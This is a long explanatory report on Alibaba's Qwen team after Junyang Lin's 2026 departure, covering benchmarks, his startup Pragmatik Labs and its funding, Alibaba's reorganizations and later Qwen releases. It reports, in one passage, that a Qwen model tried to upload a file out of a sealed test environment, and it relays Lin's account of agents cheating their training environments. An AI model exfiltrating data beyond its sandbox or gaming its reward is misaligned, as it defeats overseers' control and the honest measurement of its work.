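| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |

The October 2025 score comes from *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which describes a small model trained with reinforcement learning to narrow its search. The same paper gives 26.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so Alibaba's models of that size had become much better in one generation. Li lists Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL among the projects that used his test, along with Microsoft software and a ByteDance model.

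The three scores from September 2026 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and are for models working without tools. Nearly every model failed the test at the start of 2025, but GPT-6 Astra's 92.7 percent, with about 115 targets missed, leaves little room for improvement. The test measures only pointing. Li and colleagues left out planning and carrying out whole tasks, partly because of the software's licensing restrictions. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of longer computer tasks that gives credit for partial success, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent.

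### The two posts

In a short farewell on X, Li thanked his colleagues and said he was proud of what they had achieved, but gave no reason for leaving. He then replied to his own post: "Qwen could have had a Singapore base, all thanks to Junyang." He added that now that Lin was gone, there was no reason left "to stay here." *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen*, a blog post about the resignations, reproduces the reply.

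He seems to have been the only one of the four to give a reason in public that week. He may have had other reasons, since Hui's departure had also changed his position.

The reply is also the only direct evidence of the Singapore plan, and later accounts claimed more than Li had written. According to *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen*, the team had once planned a technical outpost in Singapore, and Lin's exit made the plan unworkable. Haider more cautiously called the base "potential" but described Lin as the driving force behind it, which is a reasonable reading of "all thanks to Junyang". However, Li did not say whether Alibaba had approved an office, set aside money or hired anyone. The phrase "could have had" is equally consistent with a project that ended when Lin resigned and one that executives had turned down months earlier.

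No job advertisement for such a base seems to have surfaced, nor any comment on it from Lin or Alibaba. Nobody has reported who cancelled it, or when. Cheng listed the subjects Qwen's staff raised with executives on March 4, and Singapore was not among them. That is weak evidence that the plan didn't exist, because a possible overseas office would have been a minor matter at a meeting about the team's breakup.

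The reorganization could have stopped the plan even if Lin had stayed. An office that worked on several stages of training would have had to report to several managers, and Lin would no longer have controlled all the staff he might have sent there. He did not pursue the plan immediately after leaving. He launched his own company in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

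### What a Singapore base could have offered

The most obvious benefit of an office in Singapore would have been recruitment, because it could have employed researchers who will not move to China because of family, language or politics. It would also have been close to the National University of Singapore, where Li was studying, so Qwen's researchers could have supervised students there and offered them jobs when they graduated.

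It is hard to say how many more people a Singapore base would have brought in. Even without one, Alibaba had recruited Li, a student in Singapore, and Steven Hoi, a former tenured professor there. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were moving back to China, which would have made an overseas office less necessary for hiring Chinese researchers abroad. The office could still have helped recruit people with no ties to China.

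Qwen also had a prominent user in Singapore. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research program that had previously used Meta's models, released a Qwen-based model for Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba said in a statement that Llama and other earlier open models had performed poorly in Indonesian, Thai and Malay, according to Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen*. A local Qwen team could have worked with AI Singapore on data for those languages, but the program was able to build on Qwen without one because the model's weights are open.

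Alibaba's commercial interest in Singapore continued after Lin left. In July 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) described the city as one of the first places where leading American and Chinese AI companies were competing for a regional foothold. So if Alibaba did drop the research base, it was probably not because it had lost interest in Singapore. But a sales office and a research group serve different purposes, so Alibaba could expand one without wanting the other.

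Computing power is a less convincing reason for a Singapore base. Qwen's researchers were short of chips, but they could use a data center in another country remotely, and a Singapore office would not have given them a larger share of Alibaba's computing budget. The extra staff might have made the shortage worse.

### The younger researchers

Every account of the younger researchers' resignations seems to go back to 36Kr, which The Decoder cited. Caixin Global wrote that several members of the team had reportedly resigned around the same time as Lin, but this could mean only Hui, Yu and Li. Recode China AI, which had its own source on Lin's status, wrote that more people might follow him but named no junior researchers.

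36Kr did not say how many people resigned, and its wording would fit either five or 20. In a core team of slightly more than 100, five resignations would have removed just under 5% of the staff, while 20 would have removed almost 20%.

It is also unclear whether these people left. According to Cheng, they submitted resignation letters, but some may have stayed. On March 4 even Lin's exit was unsettled, and the executives who met the staff that afternoon had good reason to persuade others not to leave.

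The researchers who were publicly upset also cannot be counted as having left. *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* identifies Chen Cheng as the colleague who wrote that leaving had not been Lin's choice. The post expressed shock at Lin's departure but did not announce any other departure.

Author lists provide a rough check on who stayed. At least 26 of the 64 core contributors to Qwen3-VL also appear in the report that Han and colleagues published in April 2026. At least four of the 20 core contributors to Qwen3-Coder-Next appear there too: Ruisheng Cao, Jiawei Chen, Mingze Li and Fan Zhou. The overlap makes a mass walkout less likely but doesn't rule one out, since people may have done the work before March and left before the report appeared. Missing names are also inconclusive, because many of those researchers probably worked on other models.

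The younger researchers' next jobs can't be traced without their names. Some may have joined Lin's company later in the year, and others may have moved to rivals unnoticed. No outlet appears to have reported a new employer for Li, and his homepage still listed the Qwen internship as his current work.

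## Junyang Lin's new company, Pragmatik Labs

Lin's last day at Alibaba was probably March 7, and by mid-May he had a company in Shanghai. According to Xinzhiyuan's *腾讯投了林俊旸1.4亿！前千问负责人创业，估值135亿*, he posted the essay *From "Reasoning" Thinking to "Agentic" Thinking* on X on March 26. The essay is the fullest public account of the ideas behind the company, though it does not mention his plans or his reasons for leaving Alibaba.

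### Two kinds of thinking

Lin uses the term "reasoning thinking" for working through a problem at length before answering it, as models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 do. Developers judge it mainly by whether the answer is right. Lin defines "agentic thinking" as thinking in order to act. The model does something, observes the result and adjusts its plan.

Suppose someone needs the cheapest train that arrives before a 2 p.m. meeting. A reasoning model given a complete list of times and prices can work out the answer from the list. An agent has to find the list first. It may then discover that the cheapest train has sold out and have to decide whether to keep looking or pay more. Thinking longer before the first step would not have revealed that the train was sold out.

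Lin expected agentic thinking to become dominant and to replace much of the long, isolated reasoning of earlier models. He expected this even in difficult mathematics and programming, where a model can often run a calculation or a test instead of writing more text. He thought very long reasoning was often a sign that a model was failing to prioritize.

Lin also wrote in the essay that "we did not get everything right" with Qwen3. In early 2025 many people on the team wanted a single model that could adjust the amount of reasoning to each question, and Qwen3's two modes were a step toward this. Lin blamed the problems on the data more than the model's design. A company that uses a model to label thousands of documents wants short, cheap and predictable answers, while hard problems benefit from long exploration. Training on a poorly chosen mixture of data for these two uses makes a model mediocre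 at both.

Alibaba went back to separate versions later in 2025, partly because many customers continued to want the cheaper one. Lin still thought a combined model could be good if it offered a smooth range of effort instead of two modes, and he noted that Anthropic and DeepSeek had also released combined models.

### What agents need in training

Lin concluded that developers should treat the model and its environment as one system. The environment, which includes the browsers, search engines and other software an agent acts through, makes reinforcement learning slower and more complicated. A program can check the answer to a math problem almost instantly, but a coding agent has to wait while its code runs.

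If an agent takes one minute to write a fix and the tests take four, chips that wait for every result are idle 80 percent of the time. Lin therefore wanted a cleaner separation between the system that generates attempts and the one that updates the model, so that neither has to keep waiting for the other. This probably has a drawback that he did not discuss. By the time a slow attempt is finished, training may have changed the model several times, which would worsen the mismatch between old and new versions that Yu and his colleagues designed GSPO to handle.

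Lin also argued that researchers should care as much about the quality of environments as they once did about the variety of training data. A good environment is realistic and stable, gives informative feedback and is hard to cheat. He considered cheating the hardest problem in training agents, because every new tool is a possible way to cheat. A model with a search engine can look up the answer, and a coding agent may find the finished fix elsewhere in the project's files. The Qwen team had already had to block such shortcuts while training Qwen3-Coder-Next.

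Finally, he expected more of a system's intelligence to come from its "harness", the software that connects models to tools and organizes their work. One agent might plan a project and assign parts of it to specialist agents, which would keep the details of each part out of the planner's context.

Little of this was new by March 2026. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-Coder in thousands of simultaneous environments the year before, and Lin pointed out that the Qwen team had anticipated this kind of training when it announced Qwen3. The essay is more useful as a guide to what he wanted to build. It also echoes his case for keeping Qwen's researchers and infrastructure engineers together, since he expected companies to gain an advantage by integrating the training and running of models more closely. Although the two processes would run separately, engineers would have to design them together.

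Some evidence supports his view of where agents fail. *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (Laobian Liao Keji, 2026), a self-published commentary, described two tests that Lin had worked on. In DeepPlanning, which involves planning trips of several days and complicated purchases, even leading models often exceeded overall limits on time or money. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The best model finished about a fifth of them, and models usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information or skipped final checks, rather than because they had trouble clicking buttons. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score later in the year is not comparable, because it included credit for unfinished tasks.

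### The first round, at $2 billion

The company's main operating business in China, Yuyong (Shanghai) Technology, dates from May 13, according to registry data cited by China Daily. The Information reported the same day that Lin was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of about $2 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Former Alibaba AI core figure Lin Junyang founds new lab* (2026).

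In June, Xinzhiyuan found two more Shanghai firms registered in May and June under Lin's name. He owned 99 percent of one, Bulage Technology, and controlled the other, a partnership called Gewu Zhiyong, through a more complicated structure. Xinzhiyuan cautioned that the records might belong to someone else with the same name. Later reports confirmed that Yuyong was his, and the names of the other two are consistent with his owning them as well. *Yuyong* refers to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning in context, and *Bulage* sounds like the start of the word "pragmatics". *Gewu Zhiyong* changes a classical phrase about studying things to gain knowledge into one about studying things to put them to use.

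The Information reported in June that the round had closed, according to Zhidongxi's *林俊旸官宣AI创企语用科技！腾讯投了，做Agent* (2026). Lin announced the company on X early on August 12, Beijing time, and named its investors. He did not confirm the amounts or the valuation, so the figures below depend on The Information's unnamed sources.

| Investor | Reported investment | Share of a $2 billion company |
|---|---|---|
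| Gaorong Ventures, co-lead | About $100 million | 5% |
| HSG (formerly Sequoia China), co-lead | About $100 million | 5% |
| Tencent | About $20 million | 1% |
| Shanghai Future Industries Fund | Not reported | Unknown |

*The shares are calculated from the reported amounts. The valuation includes the new money.*

The three known investments total $220 million, or 11 percent of the company. The Shanghai fund's contribution would be additional. The register shows a much smaller increase in Yuyong's capital, from 250,000 to 1.25 million yuan, but registered capital can be far below what investors pay for their shares.

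Tencent is one of Alibaba's main rivals, though its reported stake was small. Dina (2026), in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, reported that the city government set up the Shanghai fund in 2024 and finances all of its 10 billion yuan. The fund is to invest over 15 years, with a possible extension of three, which is long for an investment fund and could suit a company working on robots. The register also lists a state-controlled partnership among Yuyong's shareholders, according to Yicai's *腾讯跟投阿里千问前负责人* (2026).

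### The second round, at $5 billion

On November 20, Bloomberg reported that Pragmatik had raised tens of millions of dollars at a valuation of $5 billion. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) lists HyT Capital, CDH Investments and the carmaker Geely among the new investors. The company had been considering another round since June.

A valuation of $5 billion does not mean that anyone paid $5 billion. It is the price of one share in the latest sale multiplied by the number of shares, including all those that nobody sold. Suppose Pragmatik had 100 million shares after the first round. At $20 each, the company was worth $2 billion. It then sold one million new shares at $49.50:

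| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after the round | 100 million | 101 million |
| Price per share | $20 | $49.50 |
| Valuation | $2 billion | About $5 billion |
| Cash from the second round | | $49.5 million |

*Invented share numbers and prices, chosen to match the reported valuations.*

The new investors would own slightly less than 1 percent of the company. Their money would account for only $49.5 million of the $3 billion increase in its valuation. The rest would come from applying the new price to the 100 million existing shares. On paper, Gaorong's $100 million stake would be worth nearly $250 million, but Gaorong might not find a buyer at that price.

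"Tens of millions" could mean from about $20 million to $90 million, or 0.4 to 1.8 percent of the company. The $5 billion valuation is therefore weaker evidence of what Pragmatik is worth than the $2 billion valuation, because investors risked much less money at the higher price. The terms are not public, but these investors may also have received protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price. Those protections would make their shares worth more than Lin's, although the valuation counts all shares at the same price.

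The round may have been small for reasons other than weak demand. Pragmatik had raised several hundred million dollars only months earlier and may not have needed much more, and its existing owners would have wanted to keep as much of the company as possible. Geely could also be a useful partner because, as a carmaker, it has factories where robots could be tested, but no outlet has reported such an arrangement.

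### Agents for offices and robots

Pragmatik's website describes digital agents for knowledge work and business operations, and physical agents for long tasks in the real world. Both would reason, use tools, learn from feedback and coordinate their actions, much as Lin had proposed in his essay. The company also plans to put its research into products and use the results to guide further work.

Earlier reports had described the company's aim differently. In June, Xinzhiyuan wrote that Lin was working on robots and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The two descriptions are compatible, because a world model can give an agent a simulated place to practice. The company may have changed its emphasis over the summer, or the early reports may have covered only part of the plan.

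The robotics work continues what Lin began at Alibaba. According to Zhidongxi, he disclosed in October 2025 that he had set up a team within Qwen for robotics and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body). That team overlapped with Steven Hoi's, whereas at Pragmatik Lin can decide for himself how robotics fits with the other research.

It is less clear that one company should attempt both kinds of agent. Laobian Liao Keji argued that both must pursue a goal over many steps, and that a company can learn how to do this cheaply in software. An office agent that finds an invoice missing and a robot that finds a shelf empty both have to change their plans, and practice at one might help with the other. But the robot also has to pick up a box without crushing it, which office work won't teach it. Robots are also expensive, and their mistakes can break things. Even with several hundred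 million dollars, Pragmatik could find it hard to pay for both.

The company does not appear to have released a model or product. In June it had no product, revenue or website. It had a website in August, but the site had no demonstration or release schedule, and TechNode's short report on the November round mentioned no launch. So investors were probably paying mostly for Lin's record at Qwen and for what he might build next.

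### Who joined him

No former Qwen colleague of Lin's has been publicly identified as working at Pragmatik. Laobian Liao Keji wrote that investors were betting partly on a team from Qwen, but named no one and gave no source. The claim would be a natural guess about any company Lin founded.

The other three researchers who left in early 2026 do not seem to have followed Lin to Pragmatik. Hui had reportedly gone to Meta and Yu to ByteDance before the company existed, and no outlet has linked either to it since. Kaixin Li had written that Lin's exit left him no reason to stay at Qwen, which makes him a plausible recruit, but his next job is unknown.

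Yuyong had ten shareholders in August, according to China Daily, but those named in the press are investors. Chinese start-ups often hold employees' shares through a partnership. Gewu Zhiyong could be one of these, but nobody has reported who its partners are.

The available evidence suggests that Qwen's senior researchers dispersed, but some of the younger ones may have joined Lin unnoticed. Pragmatik was recruiting publicly by August, and people he had worked with would have been obvious candidates. Any who joined might have had reason to keep quiet about it, since Alibaba had taken Chang Zhou to arbitration over a non-compete agreement. If Pragmatik's first research paper lists its authors, it should be easier to tell whether any former Qwen researchers joined.

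## How Alibaba filled the posts and what Qwen released afterwards

In March, Alibaba set up a task force of three executives instead of naming a single successor to Lin. The March 5 letter that confirmed his departure gave Eddie Wu, Jingren Zhou and Zeming Wu, the group's chief technology officer, the job of speeding up work on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind Alibaba's other AI products. Pan and Chen reported in *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* that the task force would draw on resources from the whole company. Jingren Zhou continued to run Tongyi Lab, so he still managed the people who built Qwen, but he now shared decisions about resources with the other two executives.

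### Token Hub and the new head of post-training

Eleven days later Eddie Wu moved the lab into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub (ATH). "I will lead ATH directly," he wrote to staff on March 16. Hall's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* lists five units in the group: Tongyi Lab, the consumer app business, the business that sells access to models, an enterprise AI business called Wukong, and AI Innovation.

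TMTPost's *AI人事变阵*, a July column on reorganizations at Chinese internet companies, explained why Wu kept taking on more authority. Cloud managers wanted revenue from computing power, researchers wanted stronger models and influence among outside developers, the app's managers wanted users, and those at the shopping sites wanted sales. These aims were each reasonable but often conflicted, and Wu could coordinate all the teams.

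Jingren Zhou continued to run the lab, according to the machine-written summary of Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026). He therefore still managed the model teams day to day, while Wu could decide how much computing power they received and which products used their work.

Hao Zhou took over Yu's job. He had done AI research at Meta and Google DeepMind, and Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 lists him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy in Gemini applications, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). That experience suited the post, because post-training strongly affects how a model handles facts, including whether it invents a plot when a user asks about a novel that does not exist.

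TechNode wrote that he reportedly joined Alibaba in January and later moved to Tongyi Lab. According to the machine-written summary of Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026), Token Hub hired him, but Token Hub did not exist until March. Executives were still discussing his role at the staff meeting on March 4, and no outlet seems to have reported exactly when he started the role.

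### From Tongyi Lab to Token Foundry

On April 8 Wu upgraded Tongyi Lab to a business unit and created a technology committee for the whole group, which he headed. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) listed the other core members as Jingren Zhou, Zeming Wu and Feifei Li, a database specialist, not the Stanford professor with a similar name. Jingren Zhou became the committee's chief AI architect and ran the new unit.

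Li replaced Jingren Zhou as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and took charge of its AI infrastructure. In April, Zhou still controlled the models, but no longer the cloud technology they ran on. Lin had wanted the opposite, and had argued for bringing model researchers and infrastructure engineers closer together.

Two months later Jingren Zhou also gave up responsibility for the models. On June 8 Alibaba merged his unit with Future Life Lab, an AI group from its shopping business, to form Token Foundry. DIGITIMES's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit* reported that Wu would run it directly. Jingren Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and head of a new institute for frontier research.

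The merger also addressed some of the overlap that had troubled Tongyi Lab. Future Life Lab had developed Happy Horse, a video-generation model, while Jingren Zhou's unit had released its own, Wan2.7, in April. Bo Zheng, who had overseen Future Life Lab, brought Happy Horse into Token Foundry. DIGITIMES said this could help Alibaba coordinate staff, computing power and release plans, though the company had not publicly given that as its reason.

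Two TMTPost opinion columns differed on what the change meant for Jingren Zhou. The June column, *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗*, called it a demotion disguised as a promotion, because he gained a grand title but lost his say over budgets and products. The July column described it more neutrally as a division of labor, in which some people explore what models can do and others turn them into products. In both accounts, he no longer ran the teams that delivered Qwen.

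Rumors that he had resigned spread on Friday, June 12, and Alibaba denied them on Sunday, June 14. The June columnist took the two days of silence as a sign that negotiations were going on, but the silence is weak evidence of that, especially over a weekend. In July, TMTPost still described him as chief scientist.

### Dayiheng Liu and the planned split

Liu, who had questioned the executives on the staff's behalf in March, gradually took over much of Lin's work. TMTPost's June column said he was already responsible for pre-training, post-training and coding models, and had recently appeared at an Alibaba Cloud summit. The columnist argued that Alibaba often lets a new leader appear in public before announcing the appointment.

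In September The Information reported, citing two employees, that Alibaba had made Liu head of the Qwen language models. The employees said the appointment brought more clarity after several rounds of reorganization. Qwen had gone about six months without a publicly known successor to Lin, although Liu seems to have been doing a large part of the job for much of that time.

Liu did not have all of Lin's authority. He managed language models in a unit that Wu ran, while Zheng was an important figure in multimodal work. Hao Zhou still headed post-training. He presumably reported to Liu if Liu also remained responsible for post-training, but neither The Information nor TechNode described the reporting line.

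Alibaba appears to have carried out only part of the plan to split the team. According to TMTPost's June column, it replaced Lin's vertically integrated team with teams divided by function. Post-training had a new head from outside, cloud infrastructure was under Li, and video models were moving closer to Zheng's group. But the plan had called for separate pre-training and post-training teams, and the same column puts Liu in charge of both, along with coding. The two teams may have been formally separate, with Liu coordinating them.

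Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are each a single model that handles text, images and video, so the researchers responsible for those abilities must have planned much of the training together. Alibaba has not published an organization chart showing how they did this.

In another rumor of a departure, a social media account claimed on November 27 that Hao Zhou had left. Qwen called the story a fabrication and said it would sue. Phoenix's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026) reported that the account had written his given name with the wrong character, 浩 instead of 昊 (both pronounced *hao*). Qwen corrected the name but not his job title, which is good evidence that he still headed post-training. A company has reason to deny losing an important researcher, but explicitly denying it and threatening to sue would be embarrassing if he left soon afterwards.

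### The releases from April to November

An investor told 36Kr in March that Qwen could lose at least six months to a year rebuilding the team if the whole group left. Most of the group seems to have stayed, so later results are not a strict test of that forecast, but they can still show whether Qwen stalled.

Alibaba kept releasing Qwen models at about the same pace. Qwen4-Max, the first model of a new generation, came out nine months after Alibaba began releasing Qwen3.5, compared with nearly ten months between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Alibaba also released several intermediate versions.

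| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Qwen3.6-Plus | None reported | Record daily traffic on OpenRouter |
| By June | Qwen3.7-Max (preview) | Closed | 1475 points on Arena in August, 23rd place |
| August 3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open | 1497 points on Arena, sixth place; first on an index of agent skills |
| August | Qwen3.8 27B | Open | First among small open-weight models on a general index |
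| By October | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | Tried to send a file out of a test environment |
| November 16 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | 43 points on a newer general index, three below Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July and claimed it was second only to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model. Alibaba had not yet published any benchmarks, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*. Outside results in August came fairly close to supporting the claim.

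The first came from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Qwen3.8-Max sixth with 1,497 points and Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507. The difference between two scores is meant to predict how often voters will prefer one model to the other. With a 10-point gap, they would choose Fable 5 about 51 percent of the time, ignoring ties. Some of the models between them had even closer scores, so the exact ranking depended partly on chance.

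Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 1,485 points, and ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) described Qwen3.8-Max as the highest-ranking Chinese model for text. Five months after Lin resigned, Qwen was also only slightly behind the best American model on this measure. Arena records people's preferences, though, and voters may favor a pleasant answer over a more accurate one.

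Qwen3.8-Max also did well on a test of agents, an area where Qwen had seemed weak in the spring. On August 6 it scored 55.4 on an index of agent skills from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. It ranked first, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, according to Wallstreetcn's *Artificial Analysis榜单*. The previous Chinese record was Kimi K3's 50.1.

The small models, which many outside developers had worried about in March, did not visibly suffer either. Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index at the time, compared with a median of 9 for open-weight models of similar size. The company's *Qwen3.8 27B* ranked it first among the 135 models in that group.

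### A wider gap in November

These August scores are not directly comparable with those for Qwen4-Max, because Artificial Analysis changed its index at least three times in September and October. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a science test that most leading models had mastered with harder tests of office work and long documents. In October it introduced version 5, with new tests of programming and scientific research. Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 under the August rules does not mean it was better than Qwen4-Max, which scored 43 under the new ones.

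In its October announcement, Artificial Analysis said that 60 percent of the new index used private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the exact test. The best open-weight model trailed the leading model by 3 points on the previous version and by 12 on the new one.

Qwen4-Max was three points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It was 17 to 22 points behind the best American models, which scored 60 to 65 according to Schock's *Qwen4-Max* (2026). Schock's site uses AI to help write its articles, but the range is plausible because the leading model already had 58 in October and stronger American models came out in the following weeks.

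Qwen therefore seems to have lost its lead among Chinese developers between August and November. The August and November tests differ, so it is harder to tell how much further Qwen fell behind American companies. Some of the larger gap may reflect weaknesses the older tests missed.

Qwen4-Max was still a substantial improvement on Qwen3.8-Max. Yishui (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, reported that it scored nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index at about a third of the cost. It also ranked sixth among models for building web pages, between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

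The nine-point improvement implies that Qwen3.8-Max scored 34. This is slightly odd, because Artificial Analysis had said in October that no model with published weights scored more than 32, and Alibaba had published weights for Qwen3.8-Max. The score may come from a newer version. ModelIndex's *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists a "Qwen3.8 Max (0902)", apparently from September 2, and a more expensive "Prime" version. Alibaba may not have published the weights of either.

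Alibaba's own tests also gave mixed results. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test, by 75.7 to 74.2. On another, which involves using a computer's command line, it scored 48.5, compared with 59.6 for Opus and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. It came first on 4 of the 16 tests that Alibaba published, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

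### How Qwen4-Max became cheaper

Both flagships have 2.4 trillion parameters, but Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of them for each token, compared with 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max also needs less computation to handle long texts. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows as the text gets longer.

Yang (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*, described the alternative, in which three of every four layers compress the earlier text into a record of fixed size. The fourth selects the blocks of text that seem most relevant and processes only those. If a user uploads a 500,000-token contract and asks about the penalty for late delivery, the compressed record represents the contract as a whole, while the selective layers can return to the exact wording of the penalty clause.

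This method can fail if the model picks the wrong blocks. An exception to the penalty might be hundreds of pages away, under a heading that does not mention delivery. Designers therefore have to balance the savings against the risk of missing something.

Qwen4-Max also used about 35 percent fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max at one setting on Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional tasks. The score rose from 47.74 to 52.69, while the average cost of a task fell 62 percent, from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba also cut the price per token by 25 percent, which together with the lower token use would roughly halve the cost. Most of the remaining saving probably comes from a 70 percent discount on text that the model has recently processed, since agents reread the same material many times.

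Lower costs could matter more to Alibaba than ranking first on an index, because customers pay for each token and an agent may use millions. At $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a job with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $3.90, compared with $5.20 at the previous model's prices.

### Open and closed flagships

Wu had promised on March 5 that Alibaba would continue its open-source strategy, but he did not promise to publish every model. Qwen3.5-Omni, which Alibaba released at the end of March, was closed, according to TMTPost's June column. Alibaba's Max models from that spring were also closed.

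Qwen3.8-Max was an exception. Kanchwala reported in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.8-Max, Its Most Capable AI Model Yet* that Alibaba said at the launch it would publish the weights, and it did. PyTorchKR notes that this was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had published. Alibaba then kept Qwen4-Max closed but said it would gradually publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to Phoenix's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026).

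With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba returned to an older practice of selling access to its strongest model while giving away many of the others. Stan's article contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights it describes as open, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, when Lin was still in charge. Judged by that older practice, Wu has kept his promise, though less generously than Qwen3.8-Max might have led developers to expect.

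Publishing the smaller models probably matters more to most developers. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8-Max take up about 2.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 30 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so few people outside large companies could run it. Qwen3.8 27B would need about 27 gigabytes, which fits on a single powerful chip, and its Apache 2.0 license permits commercial use.

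Rival cloud companies have the hardware to run a model that large and sell access to it. TMTPost's June column reported that Alibaba expected access to models to become its cloud unit's largest source of revenue. If so, publishing a flagship model would become more costly for Alibaba, whoever led the research.

According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the open models, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, it said it had removed training data meant to improve cyberattack skills and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

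### Downloads, revenue and Apple

Qwen's popularity kept growing after March. Lucia (2026) reported in *Apple’s China AI partner has had a rough ride* that Hugging Face counted more than two billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or about 290 million a month, well ahead of Google and Meta. Lambert and Brand had counted 153.6 million in February, but they track fewer models, so the difference is not a precise measure of growth.

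Downloads are also slow to reflect changes in a team's health. The total covers January and February, before Lin and Yu left, and developers keep downloading old models for years.

Traffic on OpenRouter responds faster, because developers can switch models there by changing a line of code. In one week of February, no Qwen model was among the leaders. According to the machine-written summary of Caixin's April article, Qwen3.6-Plus then topped the service's ranking with a record 1.4 trillion tokens in a day. The summary's exact figures are hard to rely on, because it puts total traffic for the first quarter at 16.9 trillion tokens, which Qwen3.6-Plus alone would have matched in about twelve days at that rate. The 16.9 trillion may have been a weekly total. Even if the record is correct, it shows only that many developers tried the model, and they may not have kept using it.

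The available revenue figures come too early to show much about the departures, because Lin worked at Alibaba for most of the latest quarter they cover, which ended in March, and customers had signed many of the contracts earlier. AI products brought in 30 percent of Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers that quarter, according to DIGITIMES. AI revenue was running at an annual rate of 35.8 billion yuan and had at least doubled year on year for 11 quarters in a row, according to TMTPost's June column.

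Alibaba's plans were at least as ambitious after he left. Wu said he expected annual revenue from cloud computing and AI to exceed $100 billion within five years, according to CnTechPost. Caixin's summary put cloud revenue for the last quarter of 2025 at 43.28 billion yuan ($6.3 billion). At that rate, annual revenue would be about a quarter of what Wu expected.

The most visible endorsement came from Apple, which began testing Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, with users in China on November 4. Lucia reported that Qwen was available in parts of Siri, the writing tools and a feature that interprets images. Apple evidently still considered Qwen good enough for its customers eight months after the resignations. But Joe Tsai had confirmed the partnership in February 2025, so Apple had chosen Alibaba while all four researchers still worked there.

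### Other influences on Qwen's results

Some of the work behind the 2026 models was done before the researchers left. Qwen3.6-Plus appeared 30 days after Lin resigned, which left little time to plan and train a large model from scratch. Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of the Qwen3.5 architecture, according to PyTorchKR, so it too relied on a design from Lin's time. Its success in August is some evidence that his successors could scale up and post-train that design well, but little evidence of whether they could replace it.

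Qwen4-Max is a better test of the new leadership because its architecture differs more from the old one, though it started from ideas that Lin's team had tested. In Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, three of every four layers already compressed earlier text, and the fourth processed it more fully. The new team changed how the fourth layer works and redesigned other parts of the model.

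Alibaba also gave Qwen more support after March, which may have hidden some of the damage from the departures. Lin's researchers had complained about a shortage of chips, and Token Hub gave Wu the authority to pool computing power that separate units had controlled. Alibaba was also in the middle of a plan to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, so Qwen might have gained chips in 2026 even if nobody had left. If the extra computing power raised a model's score on an index by as much as the loss of experienced researchers lowered it, the score would stay the same even though both changes had mattered.

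The extra support may have been partly a result of the resignations. Alibaba announced the task force two days after Lin gave notice and a day after its executives heard the staff's complaints about chips. If his exit led them to act sooner, it both harmed and helped Qwen, and index scores cannot separate the two effects.

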